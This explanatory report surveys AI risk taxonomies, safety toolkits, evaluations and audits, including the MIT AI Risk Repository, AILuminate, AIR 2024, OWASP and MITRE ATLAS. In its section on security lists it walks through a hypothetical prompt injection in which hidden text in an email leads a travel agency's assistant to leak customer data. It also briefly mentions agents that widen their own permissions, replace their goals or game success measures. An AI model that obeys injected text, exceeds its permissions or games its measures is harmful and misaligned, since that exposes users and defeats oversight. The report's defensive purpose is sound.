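# Risk taxonomies and auditing in AI safety toolkits: what they cover and whether they work

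## What is an AI safety toolkit, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI safety toolkit is a package of materials that helps a team find and reduce the risks of an AI system it is building, buying or running. The materials range from spreadsheets and checklists to workshop guides, document templates and test software. A toolkit has up to three main parts. A risk taxonomy sorts the ways the system could cause harm into categories, which gives the team a place to start looking. Developer guidance covers what to do about those risks while building the system. An audit procedure sets out how people who did not build the system should check it.

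The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a spreadsheet workbook for anyone who designs, buys or runs AI products. In the web version, from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a project team looks for risks under nine headings and scores the ones it finds. The toolkit is therefore a risk taxonomy with guidance, which teams use to assess their own work.

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a website from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. A developer picks the type of model and the type of release, and the site lists baseline and recommended practices.

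Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is open-source software for testing products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The *Project Moonshot* page in the OECD's public catalogue describes two kinds of test: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, and red teaming, which is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave.

Researchers usually call all of these "responsible AI tools", but they disagree about what counts as one. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place such tools between high-level principles and low-level formulas. The principle "treat applicants fairly" is too vague for a programmer to act on. A formula that compares approval rates between two groups is exact, but most teams could not use it without help. Software that loads the team's data, applies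 the formula and displays the result is a tool. On this reasoning they dropped 17 frameworks and 35 formulas from a starting list of 243 candidates. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is much less strict and includes almost anything that makes AI more trustworthy, even employee workshops. Such a broad definition matters when someone claims that "tools work", because a result about fairness software may not apply to a workshop guide.

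### From principles to tools

Between about 2016 and 2019, governments, companies and other organisations mostly wrote statements of principle. One review counted 84, according to *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021). The statements largely agreed that AI should do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just and be explainable, but they gave developers little to act on. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) described this as a gap between the "what" and the "how" of ethics, and sorted the available methods by principle and by stage of development. They matched 106 tools and methods to the principles, according to *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025), and judged the vast majority severely limited in usability. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) give 2018 as the year when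 most technology companies became active in the area. From 161 studies of practitioners, they conclude that companies have since adopted toolkits and guidelines more widely.

Much of the early work dealt with statistical fairness in systems that score loan applicants or sort CVs. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical quality from the computing literature, and 46% of them concerned fairness. General-purpose language models raised different concerns, such as whether a user can persuade the model to help with a cyberattack, and developers packaged the tests for these as toolkits too. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publicly released its own test software and called it a toolkit (*Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*).

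The two kinds of toolkit now appear together, probably because companies build ordinary products on top of language models. A hiring assistant built this way could rank women lower than equally qualified men, and it could also obey an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists both bias in decision making and vulnerability to adversarial prompts among its five risks. On 3 June 2026, the OECD catalogue gained both a program for detecting and correcting bias and a scanner for weaknesses in language models.

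Research on whether toolkits work does not yet reflect this merger. Berman and colleagues finished searching for tools in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone applying their findings to tests of today's general-purpose models has to argue that the cases are alike.

### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

Suppose a pharmacy uses a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and the chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose when a parent asks about a child. That tendency is a hazard, a source of possible harm. The risk combines the chance that a child takes too much with how ill the child would become. If a parent follows the advice and the overdose damages the child's liver, that damage is the harm, and the event that led to it is an incident. The pharmacy can lower the risk without changing the hazard, for example by having a pharmacist approve every answer about children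 before the parent sees it.

These meanings broadly follow the definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up for the OECD in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. They define an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters here because the chatbot does not give anyone the pill itself. If the parent reads the packet and notices the mistake in time, the event is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard. A count of incidents therefore leaves out events that reveal just as much about the chatbot.

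Toolkits do not all use the words this way. CDDO defines a risk as a possible future event that affects the organisation's objectives, and its impact scale includes staff turnover and media coverage as well as costs to citizens. Under that definition, bad publicity about the chatbot would itself be a risk. A team that reduced only the bad publicity could truthfully report that it had reduced its risks without making any child safer.

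Rismani and colleagues take a more mechanical definition from safety engineering, where a hazard is a condition in which a measurable attribute is outside its expected range. For the pharmacy, the attribute might be dose accuracy, the measure might be the share of 500 test questions answered correctly, and the criterion would be the pass mark. Many of the measures they reviewed came with no guidance on where to set the pass mark. A score of 97% is hard to interpret until somebody has decided whether three wrong doses in a hundred are tolerable.

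### Evaluations and audits

Putting those 500 questions to the chatbot is an evaluation, which is a test of what a model or system does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, released in 2024, has the usual parts. A dataset holds the questions and target answers, a "solver" puts each question to the model and collects the reply, and a "scorer" grades the reply against the target.

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by people who did not build it, ending in findings. It normally includes evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes the audit, which is the formal process, from the evaluation, which is the assessment run on the model during that process. The pharmacy's auditors might well run the 500 questions. They would also ask who wrote them, whether the pharmacy chose the pass mark before or after seeing the score, whether the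 live website uses the version that the team tested, and who reads the complaints.

Papers disagree about how separate auditors must be from the developers they audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a development team's self-assessment as a "first-party audit". *AI auditing* (2024) requires an independent assessment against articulated expectations, for the purpose of accountability, but accepts auditors from the same company if they work separately from the engineers. The strictest model comes from aerospace. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) write in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that it requires external auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would arise. They reviewed 58 documents on AI auditing and found large gaps between these documents and the aerospace requirements.

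The condition about levels matters because the pharmacy's language model could pass every test while the website feeds it an out-of-date table of doses. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They want outside auditors to check these companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, and to examine the whole organisation, because tests of isolated models cannot settle those claims. At present, companies may use "audit" to mean anything from engineers checking their own work to outsiders reading internal records.

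### The chain from a risk list to fewer incidents

A toolkit cannot make anyone safer by itself. People have to act on it, in roughly this order:

1. The taxonomy names the right risks. It has a category for a wrong dose given to a child.
2. People apply it alike. Two reviewers who see the same bad answer file it under the same heading.
3. The team changes the system, say by sending every question about a child to a pharmacist.
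4. Auditors find what remains. Perhaps the rule fails when the parent writes in Polish.
5. The developer fixes that too.
6. Fewer people are harmed.

Researchers use different terms for success at different links. At the first link, coverage is the share of relevant risks, or of real harms, for which a taxonomy has a category. At the second, reliability is the extent to which different people, or the same person on two occasions, judge a case the same way. A taxonomy can have one without the other. For example, if it has no category for medical advice, the reviewers may still all agree that the wrong dose goes under "other".

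Usability is how easily the intended users can use the tool. It helps at every step where someone has to start using the tool, and most studies of these tools have tested it. Effectiveness is whether using the tool causes its intended change. Berman and colleagues stress that this is a causal claim and distinguish it from efficacy, which is success under ideal experimental conditions. A pharmacy team that handles a checklist well in a two-hour workshop has shown that the checklist can work, but not that the team will still use it a week before launch, when a manager is asking for the release. Effectiveness also depends on the aim. A documentation template may fully succeed in getting teams to write down a chatbot's limits without preventing any overdoses.

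A hypothetical example shows how losses build up along the chain. Suppose a system has 100 dangerous flaws and the taxonomy has categories for 80 of them. The team recognises 60 of those and removes 30, which leaves 70 flaws, 20 of them outside the taxonomy. If the auditors work from the same list, they can look for only the other 50. They find 25, and the developer fixes 10. No single step went especially badly, but 60 of the original 100 flaws remain, including all 20 that the taxonomy missed. Auditors with a different list might have caught some of those 20. How many people get hurt also depends on which of the remaining flaws users run into.

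The word "validated" can refer to any one of these links. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for signs of validation in 226 tools. They accepted any evidence that the creators had checked usability or effectiveness, including hypothetical case studies, but only 36.3% of the tools qualified. Hladikova and colleagues write that they "validated" their ethics tool in the American self-driving car industry. They emailed a survey to 40 companies and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the tool relatable and asked for more detail and examples. That is useful feedback on usability, but it cannot show whether any company changed a vehicle (the third link) or whether the tool prevented any injuries.

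The inference is no safer in the other direction. Incidents involving the pharmacy's chatbot would also become rarer if customers stopped using it.

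## How does a risk taxonomy sort the ways AI can cause harm?

Anyone who writes a risk taxonomy has to decide what its categories describe. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot gives a parent the adult dose for a child. A taxonomy organised by cause would list this under errors in the model's output, one organised by kind of harm would list it under physical injury, and one organised by victim would list it under children. If the categories describe where harm arises, the entry could go under the model, which got the dose wrong, or under the conversation, in which the parent believed it. All of these classifications are valid, but they point a team towards different actions.

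### Cause, harm, victim and place

Sorting risks by cause helps most with choosing a fix. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas and described each area's mechanism and the harms that could follow. For example, a model can leak private data because its training set contained that data, so the developer can remove it from the training set. They point out that the cause is an imperfect guide to the fix. The developer could also change the training algorithm or restrict who may use the model, and combining several of these measures gives more protection than using one.

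Sorting by kind of harm works even when nobody knows the cause, which makes it practical for recording complaints. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues built such a taxonomy from a review of computing research. They found that researchers agreed most about allocative and representational harms and had studied them in the most depth. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, as when software that ranks CVs passes over women. Representational harm means stereotyping or demeaning a group. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, the language model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

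Sorting risks by victim shows a team whom to consult before launch. It can also reveal that the people who would be harmed are not the people who could prevent the harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how vulnerable seven groups were to each of 24 risks, and how responsible each group was for addressing them. The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Sorting by victim works poorly when the list of possible victims is incomplete. One of the 24 risks was mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but the scoring guide didn't include AI systems as possible victims. The experts interpreted the question differently, and the researchers left those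 ratings out of their main charts.

Sorting by where harm arises tells a team what sort of test to run. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, use three layers and trace misinformation through all of them:

- **Capability:** how often does the system produce false statements? A fixed set of questions can measure this.
- **Human interaction:** do people believe the statements? That depends on who is asking and on how the product presents its answers, so the test needs real users.
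- **Systemic impact:** does public trust in shared information suffer? Here the answer depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist.

The boundaries between the layers are gradual. A tester who tries to make a chatbot misbehave learns something about the model's capability from the result and something about human interaction from the effort it took.

### Collecting 1,725 risks

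The largest attempt to bring these lists together is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database with two taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they built it because authors use the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy" can mean preventing a model from leaking its training data or freedom from government surveillance, and preventing the leak does nothing about surveillance.

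In April 2024, the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for classifications of AI risk. They also followed citations and asked experts what the search had missed. This produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from each decision and moves likely matches to the front of the queue. One condition for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unscreened.

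The team nearly missed an important paper because of that shortcut. They had named four key papers the search should find, but a bug left one of them several thousand places down the queue. They then switched to a different machine-learning model, and the paper appeared within two records.

Of the 91 documents they read in full, 43 qualified. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total included to 74. Half of the 44 recommendations up to March 2025 qualified, but only 9 of the next 78 did. The drop may mean that few broad frameworks are still missing, or that the later recommendations were further off topic.

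The reviewers excluded documents that were not in English or covered only one sector, place or category of risk. A taxonomy written only for medical diagnosis, for example, would be excluded. From the remaining documents, they copied each category and subcategory of risk in its original wording, which gave 1,725 entries.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

The entries needed common headings. Working these out from scratch would have been slow, and no published set could hold everything. Slattery and colleagues used a compromise from health research called best-fit framework synthesis:

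1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Sort a sample of the risks into its categories.
3. Set aside the risks that do not fit, and look for themes among them.
4. Add, split or rename categories to make room for those themes.
5. Repeat with more risks until every relevant one has a place.

The drawback is that the starting taxonomy influences everything after it. The authors acknowledge this and tried to limit the effect by coding each risk from its exact wording.

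They went through the procedure twice because the 74 documents were of two types. Some described how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, while others listed specific hazards and harms, and categories made for one type could not fit entries from the other.

### The Causal Taxonomy

To classify causes, the team started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It sorts pathways by when an AI becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and by why (on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or independently, through the system's own development), which gives eight pathways. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain is an example of the "after deployment, on purpose" pathway.

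The coders soon found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of it. They replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that the word confuses agents with tools (a gun is not an actor), so "actor" became "entity". The finished taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

| Question | Options | Share of coded risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity: whose decision or action causes it? | Human / AI / Other | 38% / 42% / 21% |
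| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional / Unintentional / Other | 35% / 35% / 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment / After deployment / Other | 13% / 62% / 25% |

Every risk gets exactly one answer to each question, so there are 27 possible combinations. The most common is a human causing harm intentionally after deployment, with 18% of the risks, followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment, with 14%.

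The coders recorded the cause that each document gave without judging whether the document was right. The 42% for AI therefore reflects how people write about risk, not the share of harm that AI systems cause by themselves.

### The Domain Taxonomy

For hazards and harms, the team started from a 2022 revision of the DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which kept the six areas of the 2021 version. One researcher sorted 100 risks into it. The ones that did not fit mostly involved technical failures, attacks on AI systems, races between developers and weak governance. Some of these gaps were deliberate, because in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and so had no category for an AI system that pursues its own goals.

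The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After sorting another 100 risks, they reworded labels that applied only to language models and added a category for the welfare of AI systems. After sorting the remaining 577 risks in the first version, they separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities, because how a system behaves differs from what it can do. This brought the total to 23 subdomains, and a 24th, multi-agent risks, came later.

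| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | A hiring system excludes qualified candidates |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | A model reproduces a medical record from its training data |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | A chatbot gives misleading advice about a drug |
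| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A scammer uses AI to imitate a trusted contact and asks for money |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | Someone in a mental health crisis relies on a chatbot for therapy |
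| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | A company skips safety work to stay ahead of a rival |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Driving systems that learned different countries' conventions block an emergency vehicle |

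Slattery and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as a taxonomy of effects, in contrast to the causal taxonomy, but not all of its categories are effects. Wrongful rejection for a job is an effect, while "malicious actors" and "competitive dynamics" are causes, and "lack of robustness" is a property of the system. As a result, a risk's causal code can often be predicted from its domain. As the heading "malicious actors" suggests, between 82% and 89% of the risks in each of domain 4's three subdomains are coded as intentional.

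A list made up only of harms would avoid this, but it would cover less. Slattery and colleagues matched the Shelby taxonomy to their own and found entries for 10 of the 24 subdomains, with none in domain 7. A fragile model is not a harm until it fails someone, so a list of harms has no obvious place for it, though an engineer looking for faults to fix before launch would want it included.

Credo AI, an AI governance company, used the Repository as a starting point for its own risk taxonomy, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. The MIT group also has a separate taxonomy of mitigations. The group's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a website where a reader can choose a subdomain and see the matching risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Linking records in this way is the main practical benefit of a shared taxonomy, but an awkward category in the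 original will cause problems in each dataset that uses it.

### A chatbot invents a refund policy

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot whether she can return a sofa after six weeks. The chatbot tells her that the shop gives refunds for 60 days. It has made this up, and the real limit is 30 days. She waits, the shop refuses to take the sofa back, and she loses $900. A coder might classify the case like this:

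| Axis | Likely choice | Case for another choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | AI: the chatbot invented the policy | Human: the shop never gave it the real one. Other: the loss required both a false answer and a customer who relied on it |
| Intent | Unintentional: nobody wanted this | Intentional: the shop knew about the errors and launched anyway |
| Timing | After deployment: the answer came from a live system | Before deployment: the shop skipped a test. Other: both stages contributed |
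| Domain | False or misleading information | Overreliance and unsafe use; lack of capability or robustness |
| Kind of harm | Financial loss | Loss of trust in the shop |
| Victim | The customer | The shop too, if she sues or tells her friends |
| Where it arises | Capability: the model states false policies | Human interaction: the page gave her no reason to check |

Slattery and colleagues settle some of these choices by coding the risk as the document presents it. They would code "chatbots make up policies" with AI as the entity and "companies launch chatbots without checking them" with human as the entity, even if both statements were about the same incident. The rule works for published documents but is less helpful to a shop classifying its own incident, because there is no author's wording to follow.

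Intent is hard to classify because the definition depends on whether somebody expected the outcome, not whether they wanted it. If the shop's own tests had shown that 2% of the chatbot's answers about refunds were false, and the manager had launched it anyway, some losses of this kind would have been an expected result of saving money on customer service. A strict coder could then choose "intentional", although most people would find that an odd description of the manager's state of mind.

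The choice of domain probably has the most effect on what a team does next. "False or misleading information" is the natural fit, since its definition covers incorrect information that a system generates inadvertently and material harm to people who act on it. A team that starts from this heading will probably check the chatbot's answers against the written policy. If the team starts from "overreliance", the obvious fix is to show customers a link to the policy and tell them to read it. If it starts from "lack of capability or robustness", it might test the model on unusual questions or replace it.

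The heading also affects who seems to be at fault. The documents in the Repository attribute 87% of the risks under false or misleading information to AI, but under overreliance they attribute 23% to AI and 45% to humans. If the shop files the sofa case under overreliance, it joins a group of risks blamed more often on humans than on AI, and those humans may well include the customer.

### Exhaustive or mutually exclusive

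A set of categories is exhaustive if every risk has a place, and mutually exclusive if no risk has more than one. Designers want both, so that no risk goes unnoticed or gets counted twice. This is hard to achieve for AI risks because a single event usually involves a flawed system, a person who used it and a wider setting that let the harm happen. Slattery and colleagues found that many existing taxonomies give up exclusivity to cover more risks, while others stay compact and leave some out.

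The Causal Taxonomy formally achieves both by adding an "Other" option to every question, but this puts many risks in a category that is of little use. "Other" holds 21% of the coded risks for entity and even more for intent and timing. For entity, it also mixes risks that arise from humans and AI together with risks whose source the document never made clear. The sofa case might be one of the joint risks, which an engineer would want to study as a group but cannot pick out by the code alone.

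The Domain Taxonomy's categories can overlap, but coders assign each risk only to the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Saeri and colleagues, who gave the same categories to their experts, had to explain in a footnote how "weapons and cyberattacks" differs from "dangerous capabilities", and they concede that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Assigning one category keeps the totals simple, but a reader who looks only under the other will miss the risk, and that category's count will be too low. Allowing several codes for each risk would solve this, though the percentages would then add up to more than 100.

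The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks (86%) by cause and 1,506 (87%) by domain. Of the entries they could not code by cause, 136 gave too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One of these read only "Governance - Regulation", without explaining why regulation was dangerous. Others were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". The uncoded 13 or 14% is therefore mostly due to vague source documents, and is weak evidence that the taxonomy lacks a category. A stricter test would be to have outsiders use the categories to code risks that the team had never seen. The team has not done this, and lists agreement between independent coders as future work.

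### What the counts measure

The Repository makes it easy to count how often a risk appears, but the counts depend on which documents it includes. When it opened in August 2024, it attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The figures are now 42% and 38%. This doesn't necessarily mean AI has become less to blame. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database grew from 43 documents and about 770 risks to more than 1,700 risks, and the newer documents describe causes differently.

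The counts also depend on how finely an author divides a subject. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of the entries, and unequal performance across groups makes up 1%. Yet only 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks, while 16% mention unequal performance. One of the five documents that mention multi-agent risks covers nothing else and splits the subject into many parts, each counted as a separate risk.

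A count of mentions measures neither likelihood nor severity, a limitation Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues shows that rarely mentioned risks can be rated as severe as any other. Competitive dynamics accounts for about 1% of the Repository's entries, but the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, more than any other subdomain, but was not among the experts' top five.

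The survey's ratings are only expert beliefs about the five years to 2030, and the top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other, so their exact order means little. An average for a whole subdomain also hides enormous differences between cases. For example, the sofa refund fits most naturally under "false or misleading information", the same heading as the child's overdose.

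## Why do testers, security teams and regulators use different risk lists?

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up bookings and sends replies. A stranger sends an email containing text that the assistant can read but the staff cannot see. The assistant wrongly treats this text as an instruction and sends the stranger the names, home addresses and travel dates of 200 customers.

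People who manage AI risks would record this leak differently. A tester who grades chatbot answers would call it a privacy violation, and a security engineer would call it an attack on the assistant. The agency's lawyer would want to know which rule somebody broke. An official who monitors the risk of AI-assisted pandemics might not record it at all. Each works from a list written for a particular job, and the job determines what an entry describes.

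The professions also have separate histories. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that "trust and safety" teams and "responsible AI" teams still use different terms and risk frameworks. Trust and safety mostly means protecting users from harmful people and content online. Work on AI risk also covers protecting users from the AI system and protecting the system from malicious users.

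### Lists for grading a model's answers

AILuminate is a set of safety tests for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. Its list has 12 hazards in three groups, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
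- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice. Testers can leave these out for products where they do no harm.

Testers assess a chatbot one reply at a time. They send it a prompt, and a group of language models judges whether the reply breaks the rules for any hazard. Each hazard definition therefore describes text that a judge can recognise. For example, a reply may contain information about violent crimes but must not encourage or enable them.

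The list leaves out some important questions because they are too hard to settle this way. Judges of medical, legal, financial or electoral advice check only whether the reply contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose would pass if the reply also told the parent to consult a pharmacist. Ghosh and colleagues say that the list classifies hazardous content and is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm.

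The travel agency's leak clearly falls under this list's privacy rule, which forbids revealing sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's security and gives home addresses as an example. If the assistant had sent only the customers' seat preferences, a judge might well have accepted the reply. But the version 1.0 test would probably never have provoked the leak, because its 24,000 prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask for something hazardous in a single message. At the travel agency, the user is an innocent employee and the harmful instruction comes from a third person's email. The assistant could therefore earn a top grade for privacy and still leak the customer list.

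MLCommons has since added tests. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a family of tests that still uses 12 hazard categories, with separate benchmarks for ordinary safety and for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Developers use similar lists in safety classifiers, models that screen the messages going into or out of another model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 (2025) has 14 categories. Twelve correspond to AILuminate's hazards, and the other two cover elections and the abuse of tools that run code. Google's first ShieldGemma models (2024) had four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. None of these covers privacy, so they would have given no basis for blocking the agency's email. Even with a privacy category, a filter would have difficulty identifying the email as a violation, because it would be proper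 to send the same 200 addresses to the agency's own accountant.

For agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, MLCommons has tried a series of levels instead of a list of hazards. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent must first show that it can do a given task, then that it stays within its limits. Later levels include "Confidential" (it does not reveal private information) and "Secure" (it resists attack). The levels are based on principles rather than risks because the paper's main readers are people deciding whether to buy or use an agent. Testers do not move on to the more advanced principles until an agent satisfies the basic ones. The travel agency's assistant fails at both "Confidential" and "Secure", but a buyer might learn only about the first failure.

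### Lists built from laws and company rules

A company that offers a model in several countries needs to know what each government and each competitor prohibits. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at Virtue AI and several American universities, collects these prohibitions. The team read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line. They extracted by hand each risk that a document named, then grouped the risks from the bottom up. The taxonomy sorts 314 specific risks into 45 categories, which it groups into 16 broader categories and then into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

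The total of 314 risks depends a lot on how the team counted. They combined every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72 risks, and combined discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60. Privacy and discrimination make up 132 of the 314 entries, or 42%. This detail helps when writing test questions, since a model might protect health records but still reveal locations.

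AIR 2024 lists only risks that a rule in its sample mentions. The sample also excludes guidelines that describe a good system without naming specific risks, and company policies that were too general to add new categories. A listed risk is not necessarily illegal. The EU's texts mention 23 of the 45 third-level categories, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, attaches mandatory requirements to only seven.

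The travel agency's leak fits at least two categories in AIR 2024. It is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data under legal and rights-related risks, and a breach of confidentiality under system and operational risks. Neither entry identifies who broke a rule. The company policies in AIR 2024 mostly restrict what a developer's customers may do with a model, but the agency used its assistant for ordinary business. The person who misused the model was a stranger who may never have accepted the developer's terms.

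*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) describes a safety test based on the same team's taxonomy, including all four of its levels. The researchers planned to update the taxonomy as policies changed, and there is now a good reason to. One category, disempowering workers, appeared in none of the company policies and came only from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order was rescinded in January 2025, as Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The category lost its only source, although the risk to workers remains. Auditors at Eticas were still linking their own list to the 2024 edition in July 2026.

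### Lists for finding and stopping attacks

Security teams want to know how someone could break a system and what to fix. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes one list of risks for applications built on language models (2025 edition) and another for agents (2026 edition). Each has ten entries, so a team can go through the whole list in a meeting, but many lesser weaknesses are left out. HackerOne, a security-testing company, sorts its findings under both lists to avoid forcing them into categories made for traditional web applications, according to its *Advancing AI Red Teaming*.

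An OWASP entry is usually a weakness, and the travel agency's assistant has at least three from the list for language-model applications:

- **Prompt injection:** text in an email changed what the assistant did.
- **Sensitive information disclosure:** it revealed customers' data.
- **Excessive agency:** it had permission to send that data without anyone's approval.

These entries suggest different fixes. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in emails, but some attacks may still get through. Requiring an employee to approve any message that contains customer records would limit the damage from those attacks. The list for agents also has entries for the same event, including "agent goal hijack" and "tool misuse".

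MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a much larger collection called ATLAS. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes it as a structured vocabulary of attackers' tactics and techniques, and of mitigations. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS has more than a dozen tactics and scores of techniques. A security team would describe the travel agency's case as a sequence of these, from planting the text to receiving the data, which helps the team look for a stage where they could have interrupted the attack.

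ATLAS is of little use when there is no attacker. If the assistant had attached the customer list to an ordinary reply by mistake, the customers would have lost just as much privacy, but there would be no attack technique to record. OWASP's entry on disclosure covers both attacks and accidental leaks. Neither list is meant to cover effects such as job losses.

AI agents are making it harder to separate attacks from accidents. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, from the network equipment company Cisco, adds "agentic autonomy failures" to the company's combined taxonomy of security and safety. The new heading has three techniques and eight subtechniques, and covers agents that widen their own permissions, replace their goals or game the measure of their success. All of these can happen without an outside attacker.

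### Lists in official and company frameworks

Governments need lists that suit many kinds of organisation. The *Generative AI Profile*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They range from false statements and harmful bias to environmental damage and help with making weapons. Each is a broad area of concern. Some describe harms, while others describe sources of trouble, such as faulty components from suppliers. NIST included only risks for which there was already evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The travel agency's leak would fall under both "data privacy" and "information security".

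The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a different purpose. Independent experts drafted it to help model developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and specifies four "systemic" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- large-scale cyberattacks
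- harmful manipulation of people

Each risk on the EU's list is an effect on society that comes from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The list includes loss of control, although NIST had left out such future risks a year earlier. The two bodies could agree on all the evidence and still choose differently, because NIST was advising organisations on present products and the EU wanted developers to prepare for rare disasters.

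A leak of 200 travel bookings is far too small for the code's four categories. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer might have to consider the flaw if it exposed the email of thousands of companies at once. Ordinary data law would still protect the agency's customers.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks are even narrower. They mostly classify capabilities, and each capability has a threshold at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The travel agency's leak falls far below that level, and it shows a weakness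 in the assistant rather than a capability.

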